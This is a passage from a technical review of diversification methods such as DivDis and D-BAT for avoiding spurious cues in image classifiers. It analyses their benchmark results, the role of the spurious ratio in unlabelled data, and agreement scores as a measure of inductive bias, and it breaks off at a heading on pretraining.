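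The two approaches therefore performed much more similarly here than on Waterbirds-CC, and both did poorly on the photographs. However, when Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, the gradient method learned only the handwritten digits, while DivDis's results stayed roughly the same.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets, training two networks on each.

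- In coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. ERM reached 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and D-BAT reached 90.2%.
- In MNIST-Fashion, a handwritten zero or one sits above a picture of a coat or a dress, and the clothing defines the true label. Accuracy rose from 52.9% with ERM to 94.8% with D-BAT.
- In MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%.

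DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on Lee and colleagues' version of MNIST-CIFAR, while ERM, Group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head indicated that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Both methods still fell well short of the 95.4% that one of Shah and colleagues' networks reached when trained on the photographs alone, although the networks differed. A hypothesis that avoids the digit may still not learn the photograph well.

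D-BAT's figures are for whichever of its two networks scored better on labelled validation images. In the three artificial datasets, the cue is random in those images, as it is in the test images. A developer with such images could also train on them, so comparing D-BAT only with ERM favours D-BAT. Lee and colleagues did compare DivDis with methods that train on labelled examples of the new data, and found that DivDis did better with four labels than two such methods did with 128.

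### Cues that predict most labels

The advantage is smaller when the training data include some examples that contradict the cue. On the original Waterbirds, DivDis performed about as well as JTT. On the original CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

Those JTT figures come from tuning for worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the cue as well as the label for each validation image. When JTT was tuned for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. DivDis, tuned the same way, reached 81.0% and 55.0%. It therefore needs less knowledge of the cue, but 55.0% is still poor for a two-class problem.

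The Waterbirds result has held up in an independent test. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, the best of four DivDis hypotheses reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%. D-BAT raised average accuracy on the original Waterbirds modestly, from 86.0% to 88.7%.

Lee and colleagues also tried the chest X-ray problem, where the cue, a chest drain, arose from medical practice. For pneumothorax cases without a drain, the AUC was 0.717 with ERM and 0.737 with DivDis. For cases with a drain, it hardly changed (0.904 and 0.902). The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 0.187 to 0.165. Lee and colleagues had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which is possible only if someone has already identified the cue and marked which images contain it.

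One baseline in this experiment was pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions for unlabelled images. It reached 0.721 on the cases without a drain. The diversity loss thus seems to provide some benefit beyond that of access to more images, though the effect is small.

### Changes that nobody planted

Among natural changes, the largest gain was on Camelyon17, where D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% and DivDis reached 90.4%. These are again averages, because nobody has divided the images into groups by a known cue.

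Both papers took their results for competing methods from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which compared ways of using unlabelled data. The best competitor in Lee and colleagues' table, at 86.7%, is Noisy Student, which trains a network on labels predicted by an earlier network. The table omits SwAV, which learns general image features from unlabelled images before training on the labelled ones. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for SwAV, slightly above DivDis, but results for both methods varied by about two points between runs.

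DivDis had a harder task than these competitors in one respect. Lee and colleagues gave it unlabelled images from the validation hospital, whereas Sagawa and colleagues gave their methods unlabelled images from the test hospital.

It is also unclear which cues the models stopped relying on. Sagawa and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% just by randomly altering the training images, including their colours, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. This suggests that stain colour is one misleading cue, but neither diversification paper shows that its better hypothesis ignores stain colour.

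D-BAT's gain is particularly hard to interpret because the agreement term had a weight of only one millionth. The ResNet-50 that Pagliardini and colleagues used adjusts its internal averages to the images it processes during training, so processing images from the new hospital might help even without any disagreement between the models. A run with the same images and no agreement term would separate the two effects.

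D-BAT gave almost no gain on Office-Home. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. ERM reached 50.4% and D-BAT 51.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Averaging two networks gave 52.0% with ERM and 52.7% with D-BAT. The gain was this small even though the conditions favoured D-BAT, because the unlabelled images were real-world photographs and the researchers used labelled ones to choose α. One possible reason is that no single simple cue explains the errors on Office-Home, so a second rule has less to correct. Disagreement is also less informative with 65 classes.

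### Unlabelled data from another source

In the D-BAT results so far, the unlabelled data came from the same distribution as the test data. Pagliardini and colleagues repeated most of the experiments with unlabelled data from a different distribution. For MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR, they joined the zeros and ones to pictures from other categories, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17, they used images from the validation hospital. The last column of the table gives the share of the gain over ERM that remained with this data.

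| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, same distribution as test | D-BAT, other source | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |

The loss on MNIST-CIFAR makes sense because a picture of a frog can train the second network to contradict the digit rule but contains no information about how cars differ from trucks. The network could also satisfy the agreement term by reversing the digit rule only for pictures from the new categories.

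The same decline did not occur on Coloured MNIST. Pagliardini and colleagues restricted the task to five digits and used the other five, in random colours, as unlabelled data. ERM reached 27.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and D-BAT reached 90.1%. On Office-Home, with art as the unlabelled data, ERM and D-BAT both reached 51.7%.

### Comparing DivDis with D-BAT

The 2022 results don't show which of the two methods is better. On Waterbirds, for example, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy after training on data where background and bird type were completely correlated, while D-BAT reached 88.7% average accuracy after training on data where the correlation was incomplete. Half of the birds in D-BAT's test set stand on the wrong background, so a model could average 88.7% by classifying 78.4% of those birds and 99% of the others correctly.

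The Camelyon17 figures are more comparable, although the researchers used different networks. With unlabelled images from the validation hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% and D-BAT 88.8%.

Benoit and colleagues also found that Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the Waterbirds dataset and randomly altered the images during training, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had used a published version. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on a complete-correlation variant of the published version, with the same type of network and without the random alterations. Worst-group accuracy was 70.5% for DivDis, 67.7% for D-BAT and 30.1% for ERM. The difference between DivDis and D-BAT is within the variation between runs. Both still beat ERM by about 40 points, compared with DivDis's 75-point lead over ERM in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

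## How the unlabelled data decide which rule is found

Diversification methods compare hypotheses on unlabelled data, so the second rule they learn depends on what that data contain. Benoit and colleagues describe the data with one number, the spurious ratio $r$. It is the share of unlabelled examples on which the spurious rule $h_{\text{sp}}$ and the true rule $h^*$ give the same label:

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim D_u}\big[h_{\text{sp}}(x) = h^*(x)\big]$$

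Here $D_u$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data. Suppose the spurious rule labels cows and camels by their background.

- At $r = 1$, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, as in the training set. The two rules never disagree, so no diversity loss can separate them.
- At $r = 0.5$, half the animals stand on their usual background. If this holds for cows and camels alike, the background carries no information about the animal.
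- At $r = 0$, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, so the background rule is always wrong.

The spurious ratio is the accuracy of the spurious rule on the unlabelled data, so it depends on the rule as well as the pictures. A model that uses both the background and the animal may be right on 85% of a collection in which a model that uses only the background is right on 50%.

With $q$ balanced classes, a fully random cue points to the right class $1/q$ of the time, so the ratio is 0.5 for two classes but 0.1 for coloured MNIST, which has ten digits and ten colours. The ratio is undefined when the unlabelled inputs belong to none of the classes, as when D-BAT's second network trained on pictures of frogs and cats for a task about cars and trucks.

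### A task with an exact solution

Benoit and colleagues worked out the effect of $r$ in Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional task. The labelled points fill the upper left (class 0) and lower right (class 1) quadrants of a square. The true rule assigns class 1 to the right half and the spurious rule assigns it to the lower half, so the two conflict in the upper right and lower left quadrants.

The analysis allows only straight boundaries through the centre, so one angle β, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, describes each hypothesis. The spurious rule has an angle of 0°, the true rule 90° and the inverse of the spurious rule 180°. Every angle from 0° to 90° fits all the labelled points. Benoit and colleagues assume that the first hypothesis is the spurious rule and calculate what the second will be.

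At $r = 0$, the unlabelled points fill only the two conflicting quadrants. To raise $r$, Benoit and colleagues extend both regions sideways into the labelled quadrants. In the upper half of the square, the unlabelled points fill a strip of height 1 that runs from $x_1 = -r/(1-r)$ to $x_1 = 1$. The strip has area $1/(1-r)$, and a fraction $r$ of that area lies left of the vertical axis, where the two rules agree. The lower half contains the same strip rotated by 180°.

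DivDis-Seq, which trains hypotheses one at a time with the DivDis loss, favours a second hypothesis that is statistically independent of the first. In this symmetrical task, that means agreeing with the first on exactly half the unlabelled points. The first hypothesis assigns class 0 to the whole upper strip, so the second disagrees with it to the right of its own boundary. For angles between 45° and 90°, that region is a unit square minus a triangle of height 1 and base $\cot\beta$. Setting its area to half the strip gives

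$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cot\beta = \frac{1}{2(1-r)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cot\beta = \frac{1-2r}{1-r}$$

The table shows the resulting angles and the accuracy of each boundary on the whole square. The D-BAT columns follow the proof of Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 1.

| $r$ | DivDis-Seq angle | DivDis-Seq accuracy | D-BAT angle | D-BAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75% | 90° | 100% |
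| 0.25 | about 56° | 83% | 180° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100% | 180° | 50% |

At $r = 0$, DivDis-Seq learns the diagonal boundary that ERM learned in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The true rule is then the exact inverse of the spurious rule on the unlabelled points, so the DivDis loss penalises it.

Pagliardini and colleagues' objection to mutual information depends on the value of $r$. They tested both measures of diversity on this task and found that maximising disagreement selects the true rule, while minimising mutual information selects the diagonal. But they placed unlabelled points only in the two conflicting quadrants, which makes $r = 0$. In Lee and colleagues' original task, the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants, so $r = 0.5$ and mutual information selects the true rule.

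Unbalanced classes change the ratio that suits DivDis. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, prove that the true pair of rules reaches the lowest possible mutual information only when

$$r = p_1(0)\,p_2(0) + p_1(1)\,p_2(1)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the share of unlabelled examples to which the first rule gives label 0, and so on. The right-hand side is 0.5 whenever at least one of the rules splits the data evenly. In their version of CelebA-CC, where few people are blond, the two sides match at a ratio of about 0.25. For D-BAT, the corresponding proof gives $r = 0$ whatever the class balance. Both proofs consider the diversity loss alone, without the labelled data, and a loss that ranks the true pair first does not guarantee that training will find it.

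### When disagreement outweighs the labels

In the D-BAT half of Proposition 1, the true rule and the inverse of the spurious rule disagree equally with the first hypothesis at $r = 0$, and the labelled points rule out the inverse. At $r = 0.5$, only the inverse disagrees with the first hypothesis on every unlabelled point. The true rule agrees with the first hypothesis on half of them, and D-BAT penalises this agreement.

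A hypothesis that fits the labels must agree with the spurious rule on those points, because they lie in the labelled quadrants. If the second hypothesis had to classify every labelled point correctly, its angle would have to stay between 0° and 90°. Within that range, its disagreement with the spurious rule rises steadily up to 90°. A method that counted disagreements under this requirement would therefore find the true rule at any $r$ below 1. D-BAT fails at $r = 0.5$ because it adds label fit and disagreement together in one objective, so a large enough gain in disagreement can outweigh errors on the labelled points.

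Benoit and colleagues write that D-BAT returns the inverse rule "regardless of" both the training loss and α, the weight of the diversity loss. Their proof assumes hard margins, meaning every predicted probability is 0 or 1. Wherever the second hypothesis agrees with the first, the agreement penalty is then −log 0, which is infinite, so the proof rules out the true rule. But cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is also infinite under hard margins when a hypothesis misclassifies a labelled point, and the inverse rule misclassifies all of them. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them does not show which rule D-BAT returns. Ruling out the true rule this way works only if the training loss is bounded and the agreement penalty is not.

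If both terms are bounded, α matters. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, express D-BAT's aim by counting disagreements and errors instead of taking logarithms. The second hypothesis should maximise

$$\alpha \Pr_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[h_2(x) \ne h_1(x)\big] - \Pr_{\text{labelled}}\big[h_2(x) \ne y\big]$$

At $r = 0.5$, the true rule disagrees with the first hypothesis half the time and makes no errors, so it scores $\alpha/2$. The inverse rule always disagrees and is always wrong on the labelled data, so it scores $\alpha - 1$. The true rule scores higher if $\alpha$ is below 2.

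The result is similar if every prediction has a realistic confidence of 0.9. With D-BAT's actual loss and α = 1, the true rule has a lower total loss (1.06) than the inverse rule (2.50). With α = 5, the inverse rule has the lower loss, at 3.29 compared with 4.89. The two losses are equal when α is about 2.9, and this threshold falls towards 2 as confidence rises.

Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that outside the hard-margin case, α must be large enough to enforce diversity. They trained linear classifiers with soft margins on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from the true rule towards the inverse rule as $r$ rose from 0 to 0.5, whereas under the hard-margin proof it should jump as soon as $r$ exceeds 0. Small neural networks with curved boundaries behaved similarly. At ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified some of the training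 data, while DivDis-Seq's did not. These experiments confirm that the failure can happen in practice, but not that it happens at every α.

Rewriting D-BAT's loss helps explain why it prefers $r = 0$. With two classes and a fully confident first hypothesis, the loss on an unlabelled input equals the ordinary classification loss for that input with the opposite of the first hypothesis's label. D-BAT thus trains the second hypothesis partly on invented labels. If the first hypothesis follows the spurious rule, a share $r$ of those labels is wrong, so they are all correct at $r = 0$ and no more accurate than coin flips at $r = 0.5$.

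### Experiments with images

Benoit and colleagues next varied $r$ in MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion. They kept the training set's pairing, such as zeros with cars, in a share $r$ of the unlabelled images and reversed it in the rest. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on images with random pairings, always reporting the best hypothesis.

On both datasets, D-BAT did best at $r = 0$, while DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at $r = 0.5$. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as $r$ moved away from each method's best value. All three methods fell to chance as $r$ approached 1. Any method that relies on disagreement would do the same, because at $r = 1$ the digit and the photograph always lead to the same label.

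On CelebA-CC, where hair colour is the label and gender the cue, the effect was much smaller. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Method | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but switching to the other method's preferred ratio lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis-Seq. DivDis-Seq did about as well at its worse ratio as D-BAT did at its better one. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 1, which removed the conflicting examples altogether, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for D-BAT and 12.9 for DivDis-Seq. For these faces, having conflicting examples in the unlabelled data mattered far more than having the share of them that suited the loss. Average accuracy may also hide larger changes for small groups such as blond men.

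Daniels and colleagues repeated the test on six image, text and artificial datasets, with spurious ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (they report a "mix rate", which equals $1 - r$ when there are two rules). They measured how well the two hypotheses together captured the intended feature and the cue. Averaged over the datasets, DivDis again did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 0, and each did worse as the ratio moved away from its best value. Daniels and colleagues were introducing a competing method, but they had no stake in which of DivDis and D-BAT did better. Their diversity weights for D-BAT ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, compared with the 5 that Benoit and colleagues used for their main image experiments, so D-BAT does not do best at $r = 0$ just because disagreement is given a very large weight.

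D-BAT's original results fit this pattern less well. According to the appendix of Pagliardini and colleagues' paper, the digit in each MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR test image is a randomly chosen zero or one. Their main experiments drew the unlabelled images from the same distribution as the test images, so $r$ was about 0.5. Under Proposition 1, D-BAT should have learned the inverse of the digit rule, which is right on half the test images. Instead, it reached 94.8% accuracy on MNIST-Fashion and 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR.

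The weight α may be part of the explanation, since Pagliardini and colleagues used values of at most 1 in all their experiments, which is below the threshold in the two-dimensional task. Choosing the better network on labelled validation images would also have helped. D-BAT can still work at a ratio of 0.5, but the second network could also learn the inverse rule, and the training settings influence which rule it learns.

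By contrast, coloured MNIST suited D-BAT from the start. Its unlabelled images show ten digits in random colours, so the first network's colour rule is right on only a tenth of them. The first image tests of DivDis also favoured it, because Lee and colleagues removed any correlation between digit and photograph from the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR images.

### Tuning the weight of the diversity loss

A developer might try to compensate for a mismatch between the loss and the unlabelled data by changing α. Benoit and colleagues tested this on MNIST-CIFAR. For each spurious ratio, they tried several values of α and kept the one with the highest accuracy on labelled validation images in which the digit was random. Many developers would not have such images. Even with this tuning, D-BAT did best at $r = 0$ and DivDis at $r = 0.5$, and both declined at other ratios much as before.

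Larger values of α generally gave higher accuracy in this test. This is surprising because a smaller α protects D-BAT from learning the inverse rule in the two-dimensional task. A likely reason is that the linear analysis compares only the best possible value of each objective, whereas a network trained by gradient descent also has to be pushed away from the easy digit rule. A small α may keep the second network's predictions consistent with the labels but not push it hard enough to learn the photograph. Benoit and colleagues did not report the same search for MNIST-Fashion, the dataset on which D-BAT's original result was strongest.

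The original Waterbirds dataset illustrates both risks. Half the birds in its validation and test sets are on the wrong background, so a rule that uses only the background has a spurious ratio of 0.5. But the training set also contains some mismatched birds, and an ERM model trained on it uses the bird as well as the background. In Daniels and colleagues' experiment, ERM averaged 84.7% accuracy on the test images. Relative to that model, the spurious ratio is about 0.85, and a second model that always contradicted it would be right only about 15% of the time.

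D-BAT did poorly under these conditions. The hypothesis that Daniels and colleagues matched to the bird label averaged 60.2% and varied widely between runs. When they instead trained the first hypothesis on background labels, the second reached 89.6%. They suggest that the first hypothesis had now learned a cleaner background rule, which disagrees with the bird rule more often. Both experiments used the same pictures, but the ratio relative to the first hypothesis had presumably fallen from about 0.85 to nearer 0.5.

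Pagliardini and colleagues avoided such a collapse with an α of 0.0001, which they chose using labelled validation images, and their D-BAT model did slightly better than ERM on Waterbirds. The two experiments also differed in training length, optimiser and how the researchers selected a hypothesis, so α may not account for the whole difference. But a very small weight plausibly limits both the harm and the benefit of disagreement when the first model is already mostly right.

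Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that DivDis can be tuned without labels from the new data. They varied the weights of its two diversity terms on Waterbirds and found that settings with high accuracy on held-out labelled source data also had high worst-group accuracy on the new data. This makes sense if bad settings damage the fit to the labels, but source accuracy cannot help choose between two hypotheses that fit the source data equally well when only one transfers. The unlabelled data in this test were also close to the ratio that suits DivDis, so the finding may not carry over to other ratios.

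### Recognising the unlabelled data

The spurious ratio describes only how labels relate to a cue. The unlabelled inputs may also look different from the labelled ones in some irrelevant way, which would allow the shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues name as a limitation of D-BAT.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures of cows and camels all came from a different camera, which printed the date in one corner. A second hypothesis could predict the animal from the background when there is no date and predict the opposite when there is one. This would minimise D-BAT's loss, even though the hypothesis had learned nothing about animals.

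The damage this does depends on $r$. The hypothesis is right on a share $1 - r$ of the stamped pictures. At $r = 0.5$ it is no better than guessing on them, and a developer could detect this with a few labels. At $r = 0$ it is right on all of them, so a developer who used labelled pictures from the same camera to choose between the hypotheses would select it, and would discover the mistake only when the model labelled an unstamped cow on sand as a camel.

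The objective in Marchant and colleagues' paper shows why the labels offer no protection. They rewrite it so that the best answer can be chosen separately for each input. Where the first hypothesis matches the training label, another hypothesis that contradicts the label gains α times the density of unlabelled data at that input, but incurs a penalty equal to the density of labelled data there. A sufficiently flexible hypothesis will therefore contradict the label wherever the gain exceeds the penalty. If the unlabelled inputs have a feature that no labelled input has, the labelled density at those inputs is zero, so disagreement there carries no penalty, however small α is. In practice a small α can still help, because a network's answers to different inputs are not independent and it may learn the shortcut more slowly.

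The controlled image experiments cannot reveal this problem. In MNIST-CIFAR at $r = 0$, the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones only in having the opposite pairs of digit and photograph, so a network can identify an unlabelled image only by detecting that the two do not match. If it reverses the digit rule for exactly those images, it gives the same answers on every image as a network that follows the photograph, as intended.

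Natural data rarely have this property, because pictures from a new hospital or camera can also differ in colour, sharpness or framing. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that they described the unlabelled data only by the spurious ratio and that other properties may matter.

Irrelevant features in the unlabelled data can also mislead DivDis. It needs a second hypothesis that disagrees with the first on about half the unlabelled inputs, and any such feature that splits those inputs could produce that disagreement. If half the unlabelled pictures had a date stamp, the second hypothesis could apply the background rule but reverse it for the stamped pictures. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for their own method. They suggest using domain adaptation techniques that penalise a network for representing labelled and unlabelled inputs differently, which would make a date stamp harder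 to use, but they had not yet tested this.

### Estimating the ratio without labels

Benoit and colleagues propose two ways to deal with an unfavourable ratio. Developers could mix the two diversity losses in proportions based on an estimate of $r$, or collect unlabelled data with a chosen ratio. Both require knowing something about the true labels.

In general, the labelled and unlabelled data do not determine $r$. In the two-dimensional task, suppose the unlabelled points fill the square and the first hypothesis divides it into an upper and a lower half. Then $r$ is 0.5 if the true rule divides the square into left and right, and 0.75 if the true boundary is the diagonal. If the first hypothesis is correct, its accuracy on the unlabelled data is 1. All three rules fit the labelled points, so a method that estimates $r$ must assume something more about the true rule.

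Knowing how common each class and each cue value is can narrow the range of possible ratios. Suppose 90% of the unlabelled pictures show grass, but only half show cows and the rest show camels. At least 40% of the pictures must then show camels on grass, so a rule based on the background is wrong on at least 40% of them. It can be wrong on at most 60%, so the ratio lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If grass and cows each appear in half the pictures, however, the ratio could be anything from 0 to 1. This approach also requires someone to have identified the cue.

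Another approach, like the derivation of D-BAT, uses disagreement to limit how wrong the first hypothesis could be. Marchant and colleagues build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on labelled data and disagree with it on unlabelled data. If the first hypothesis makes no errors on the labelled data and the true rule is among the rules the critic could learn, then

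$$1 - r \le \max_{g}\Big(\Pr_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[g(x) \ne h_1(x)\big] - \Pr_{\text{labelled}}\big[g(x) \ne h_1(x)\big]\Big)$$

where $g$ ranges over the possible critics. This gives a lower limit on $r$ but not an estimate of it. A critic that can recognise the unlabelled data could disagree with the first hypothesis on all of it, and the limit would then be zero.

The bound also fails if training does not find the maximum disagreement. Gradient descent cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements, so researchers use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Marchant and colleagues prove that two existing surrogates can miss the true maximum even when optimised perfectly. Their own surrogate found a larger value in almost 80% of the cases they tested, so many earlier estimates were too low. They note that D-BAT's loss also has no formal guarantee of reaching the maximum.

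Daniels and colleagues estimate the ratio by training their method repeatedly, each time requiring the hypotheses to disagree on a larger share of the unlabelled data. While that share is below the true rate of conflict between the two rules, there are enough inputs on which the rules differ to meet the requirement, and the loss on held-out data should stay roughly constant. Once the share exceeds that rate, the hypotheses must also disagree on inputs where the rules agree, and the loss should rise.

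The signal was very strong on their artificial image datasets and moderately strong on the realistic ones. However, they chose the cut-off for an acceptable loss knowing the true rate and the test results, and they describe it as somewhat ad hoc. The procedure also needs many training runs. It could mislead if there is a date stamp, since hypotheses that use the stamp can disagree on as many inputs as the method requires without raising the loss.

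A few labels would give a more direct answer. If a developer labels ten randomly chosen inputs and the first hypothesis is wrong on all ten, a ratio of 0.5 is very unlikely, because it would produce that result only about one time in a thousand. A hundred labels would usually put the estimate within about ten percentage points of the true ratio. The sample has to be random. DivDis chooses a hypothesis using labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most, so reusing those labels would make the first hypothesis look less accurate than it is.

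Data with a ratio of 0.5 are much easier to collect than data with a ratio of 0. A developer who knows that backgrounds may mislead the model could photograph cows and camels where they use the same ground, without recording which animal is in each picture. To get a ratio of 0, the developer would have to ensure that every animal stands on the wrong background. With two classes, the background would then reveal every label, since an animal on sand must be a cow. The developer could train on those labels and would not need a diversity loss.

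## How architecture and pretraining decide which rule is found

With a suitable spurious ratio, a diversity loss can separate the intended rule from the spurious one. Training may still not find the intended rule, because many other rules can satisfy the loss equally well. Benoit and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines which of these rules a network learns.

### What the diversity loss leaves open

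A second hypothesis could label 100 unlabelled pictures as cow or not cow in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training set perfectly and still produce any of these labellings, because the training labels do not constrain its answers on other pictures. Benoit and colleagues conclude that covering the possibilities might take exponentially many hypotheses.

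The DivDis loss does little to narrow down the possible labellings. It is lowest whenever the second hypothesis labels as "cow" 25 of the 50 pictures that the first labels as cows and 25 of the other 50. About $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ labellings, or one in every 80, meet this condition, and nearly all of them follow no recognisable pattern. If training produced one of these at random, the second hypothesis would be right on about half the pictures.

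D-BAT is stricter when there are two classes, because only one labelling contradicts the first hypothesis on every unlabelled picture. The learning algorithm still determines the first hypothesis, and therefore what the second has to contradict. It also determines how the second hypothesis labels pictures outside the unlabelled set.

### The agreement score

Studying this bias requires a measure of how readily a learning algorithm learns a given labelling. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) uses one called the agreement score.

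1. Label a set of training images according to the rule under test.
2. Train two networks on those labels, using the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights.
3. Run both networks on new images and record the share to which they give the same label.

In symbols, the agreement score of a labelling $\tau$ is

$$\text{AS}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{w_1, w_2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x; w_1) = f(x; w_2)\big]$$

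where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of two networks trained on $\tau$, $x$ is a new image, and the bracket equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they do not. The calculation needs no labels for the new images.

If the training labels follow a pattern that the algorithm learns easily, both networks learn it and agree on new images. If the labels are random, each network can only memorise them, so its answers on new images depend largely on chance details of training. With two classes, the networks then agree only about half the time.

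Atanov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made 20 natural labellings by dividing the classes into two groups of five, and 20 random ones. The natural labellings had clearly higher scores with all three architectures they tried:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every input pixel to every unit of its first layer;
- ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image;
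- a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate.

The score also works when the networks have the same starting weights. It still separated natural from random labellings when the networks differed only in the order of their training examples, or only through small random variations in a graphics processor's calculations. The score is less informative for very small training sets, because networks trained on a few random labels barely move from their starting point and so agree for reasons unrelated to the data.

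A high score shows that networks converge on the same answers, which need not be the correct ones. Atanov and colleagues prove that

$$\text{ACC}(\hat{\tau}) \ge \text{AS}(\tau) \ge 2\,\text{ACC}(\tilde{\tau}) - 1$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}$ is any way of labelling the new images, $\hat{\tau}$ is the labelling that gives each new image the networks' most common answer, and ACC is the networks' average accuracy when a given labelling counts as correct. The right-hand inequality means that networks with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of images, since two networks can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The left-hand inequality means that networks with a score of 0.9 are at least 90% accurate on some labelling, but this could be the reverse of the true one. For example, two networks that classify cows and camels by background would agree that almost every cow in the desert is a camel.

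A rule can also have a high score without meaning anything to a person. In one test by Atanov and colleagues, the label depended only on whether a single fixed pixel was greener than a threshold. This rule scored about 0.98, and a trained network reached 96% accuracy. The network's accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, which shows that it used that pixel.

### Adversarial splits

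Atanov and colleagues also searched for new labellings with high scores. One network proposed labels for the CIFAR-10 images, and two fresh networks trained on those labels for 50 steps. Gradient descent then adjusted the proposing network so that the other two would agree more often. An additional loss term kept the proposed labellings different from one another. With ResNet-18, the search produced 32 high-scoring labellings, and pairs of them were on average almost as dissimilar as possible. Some split the images by colour, with blue images in one class and orange ones in the other.

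The researchers use these labellings to create a spurious cue in an existing dataset without changing any image or label. They divide the dataset so that a discovered labelling matches the human one on every training image and contradicts it on every test image, which they call an adversarial split. For example, if the discovered labelling separates blue from orange and the human one separates vehicles from animals, the training set contains only blue vehicles and orange animals, and the test set contains only orange vehicles and blue animals.

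When Atanov and colleagues extended the method to the original ten classes of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 41%, compared with 78% for a random split of the same size. Accuracy also fell from 94% to 42% for blond hair in CelebA and from 59% to 29% on ImageNet. For these two datasets, they skipped the search and used the output of a network with random weights as the second labelling, because they had found on CIFAR-10 that such outputs have agreement scores of about 0.85.

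The score also helps predict which of two matching labellings a network will learn. Atanov and colleagues took ten discovered and four human labellings, built a split from every pair, and trained a network on each split. When one labelling had a sufficiently higher score than the other, the network followed it on the test images. When the scores were close, the network followed neither. Networks trained on such a split still mostly agreed with one another, so they had learned some third rule. This is a correlation on one dataset, and Atanov and colleagues say that explaining it will require theory.

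### Structured but wrong hypotheses

ERM should find a hypothesis that suits the learning algorithm, but a diversity loss might push the other hypotheses towards arbitrary labellings. To test this, Benoit and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and chose a discovered labelling with a high agreement score as the spurious cue. This labelling matched the true labels on all the training images and on half the unlabelled ones. They trained D-BAT and DivDis without pretraining, treated each resulting hypothesis as a labelling, and computed its agreement score using the same kind of network.

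The table gives each hypothesis's agreement score and its accuracy, which is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

| Dataset and network | True labelling, score | D-BAT, score and accuracy | DivDis, score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.83 | 0.82, 60.1% | 0.81, 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.80 | 0.89, 56.1% | 0.85, 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 0.76 | 0.90, 59.2% | 0.87, 57.7% |
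| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.89, 25.3% | 0.91, 28.9% |

Random labellings scored 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on Waterbirds. They probably scored above 0.5 because they kept the true labels on the training images and were random only elsewhere. The diverse hypotheses scored about as high as the true labelling or higher, so they followed some consistent pattern. But their accuracy was little better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on Waterbirds.

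The spurious ratio could explain D-BAT's poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the ratio was 0.5 and D-BAT does best at 0. It can't explain why DivDis also did poorly, since a ratio of 0.5 suits DivDis. The hypotheses evidently differed from the spurious rule but didn't match the intended one. In terms of the four premises for diversification, the unlabelled data separated the rules, but training did not find the intended one.

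Benoit and colleagues consider the high scores notable because the diversity loss could have destroyed the fit with the inductive bias. The scores are less surprising given that even an untrained network's output can score about 0.85. Almost any function that a network computes may fit the inductive bias of another network of the same kind, so the low accuracies are more informative than the high scores.

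### The effect of pretraining

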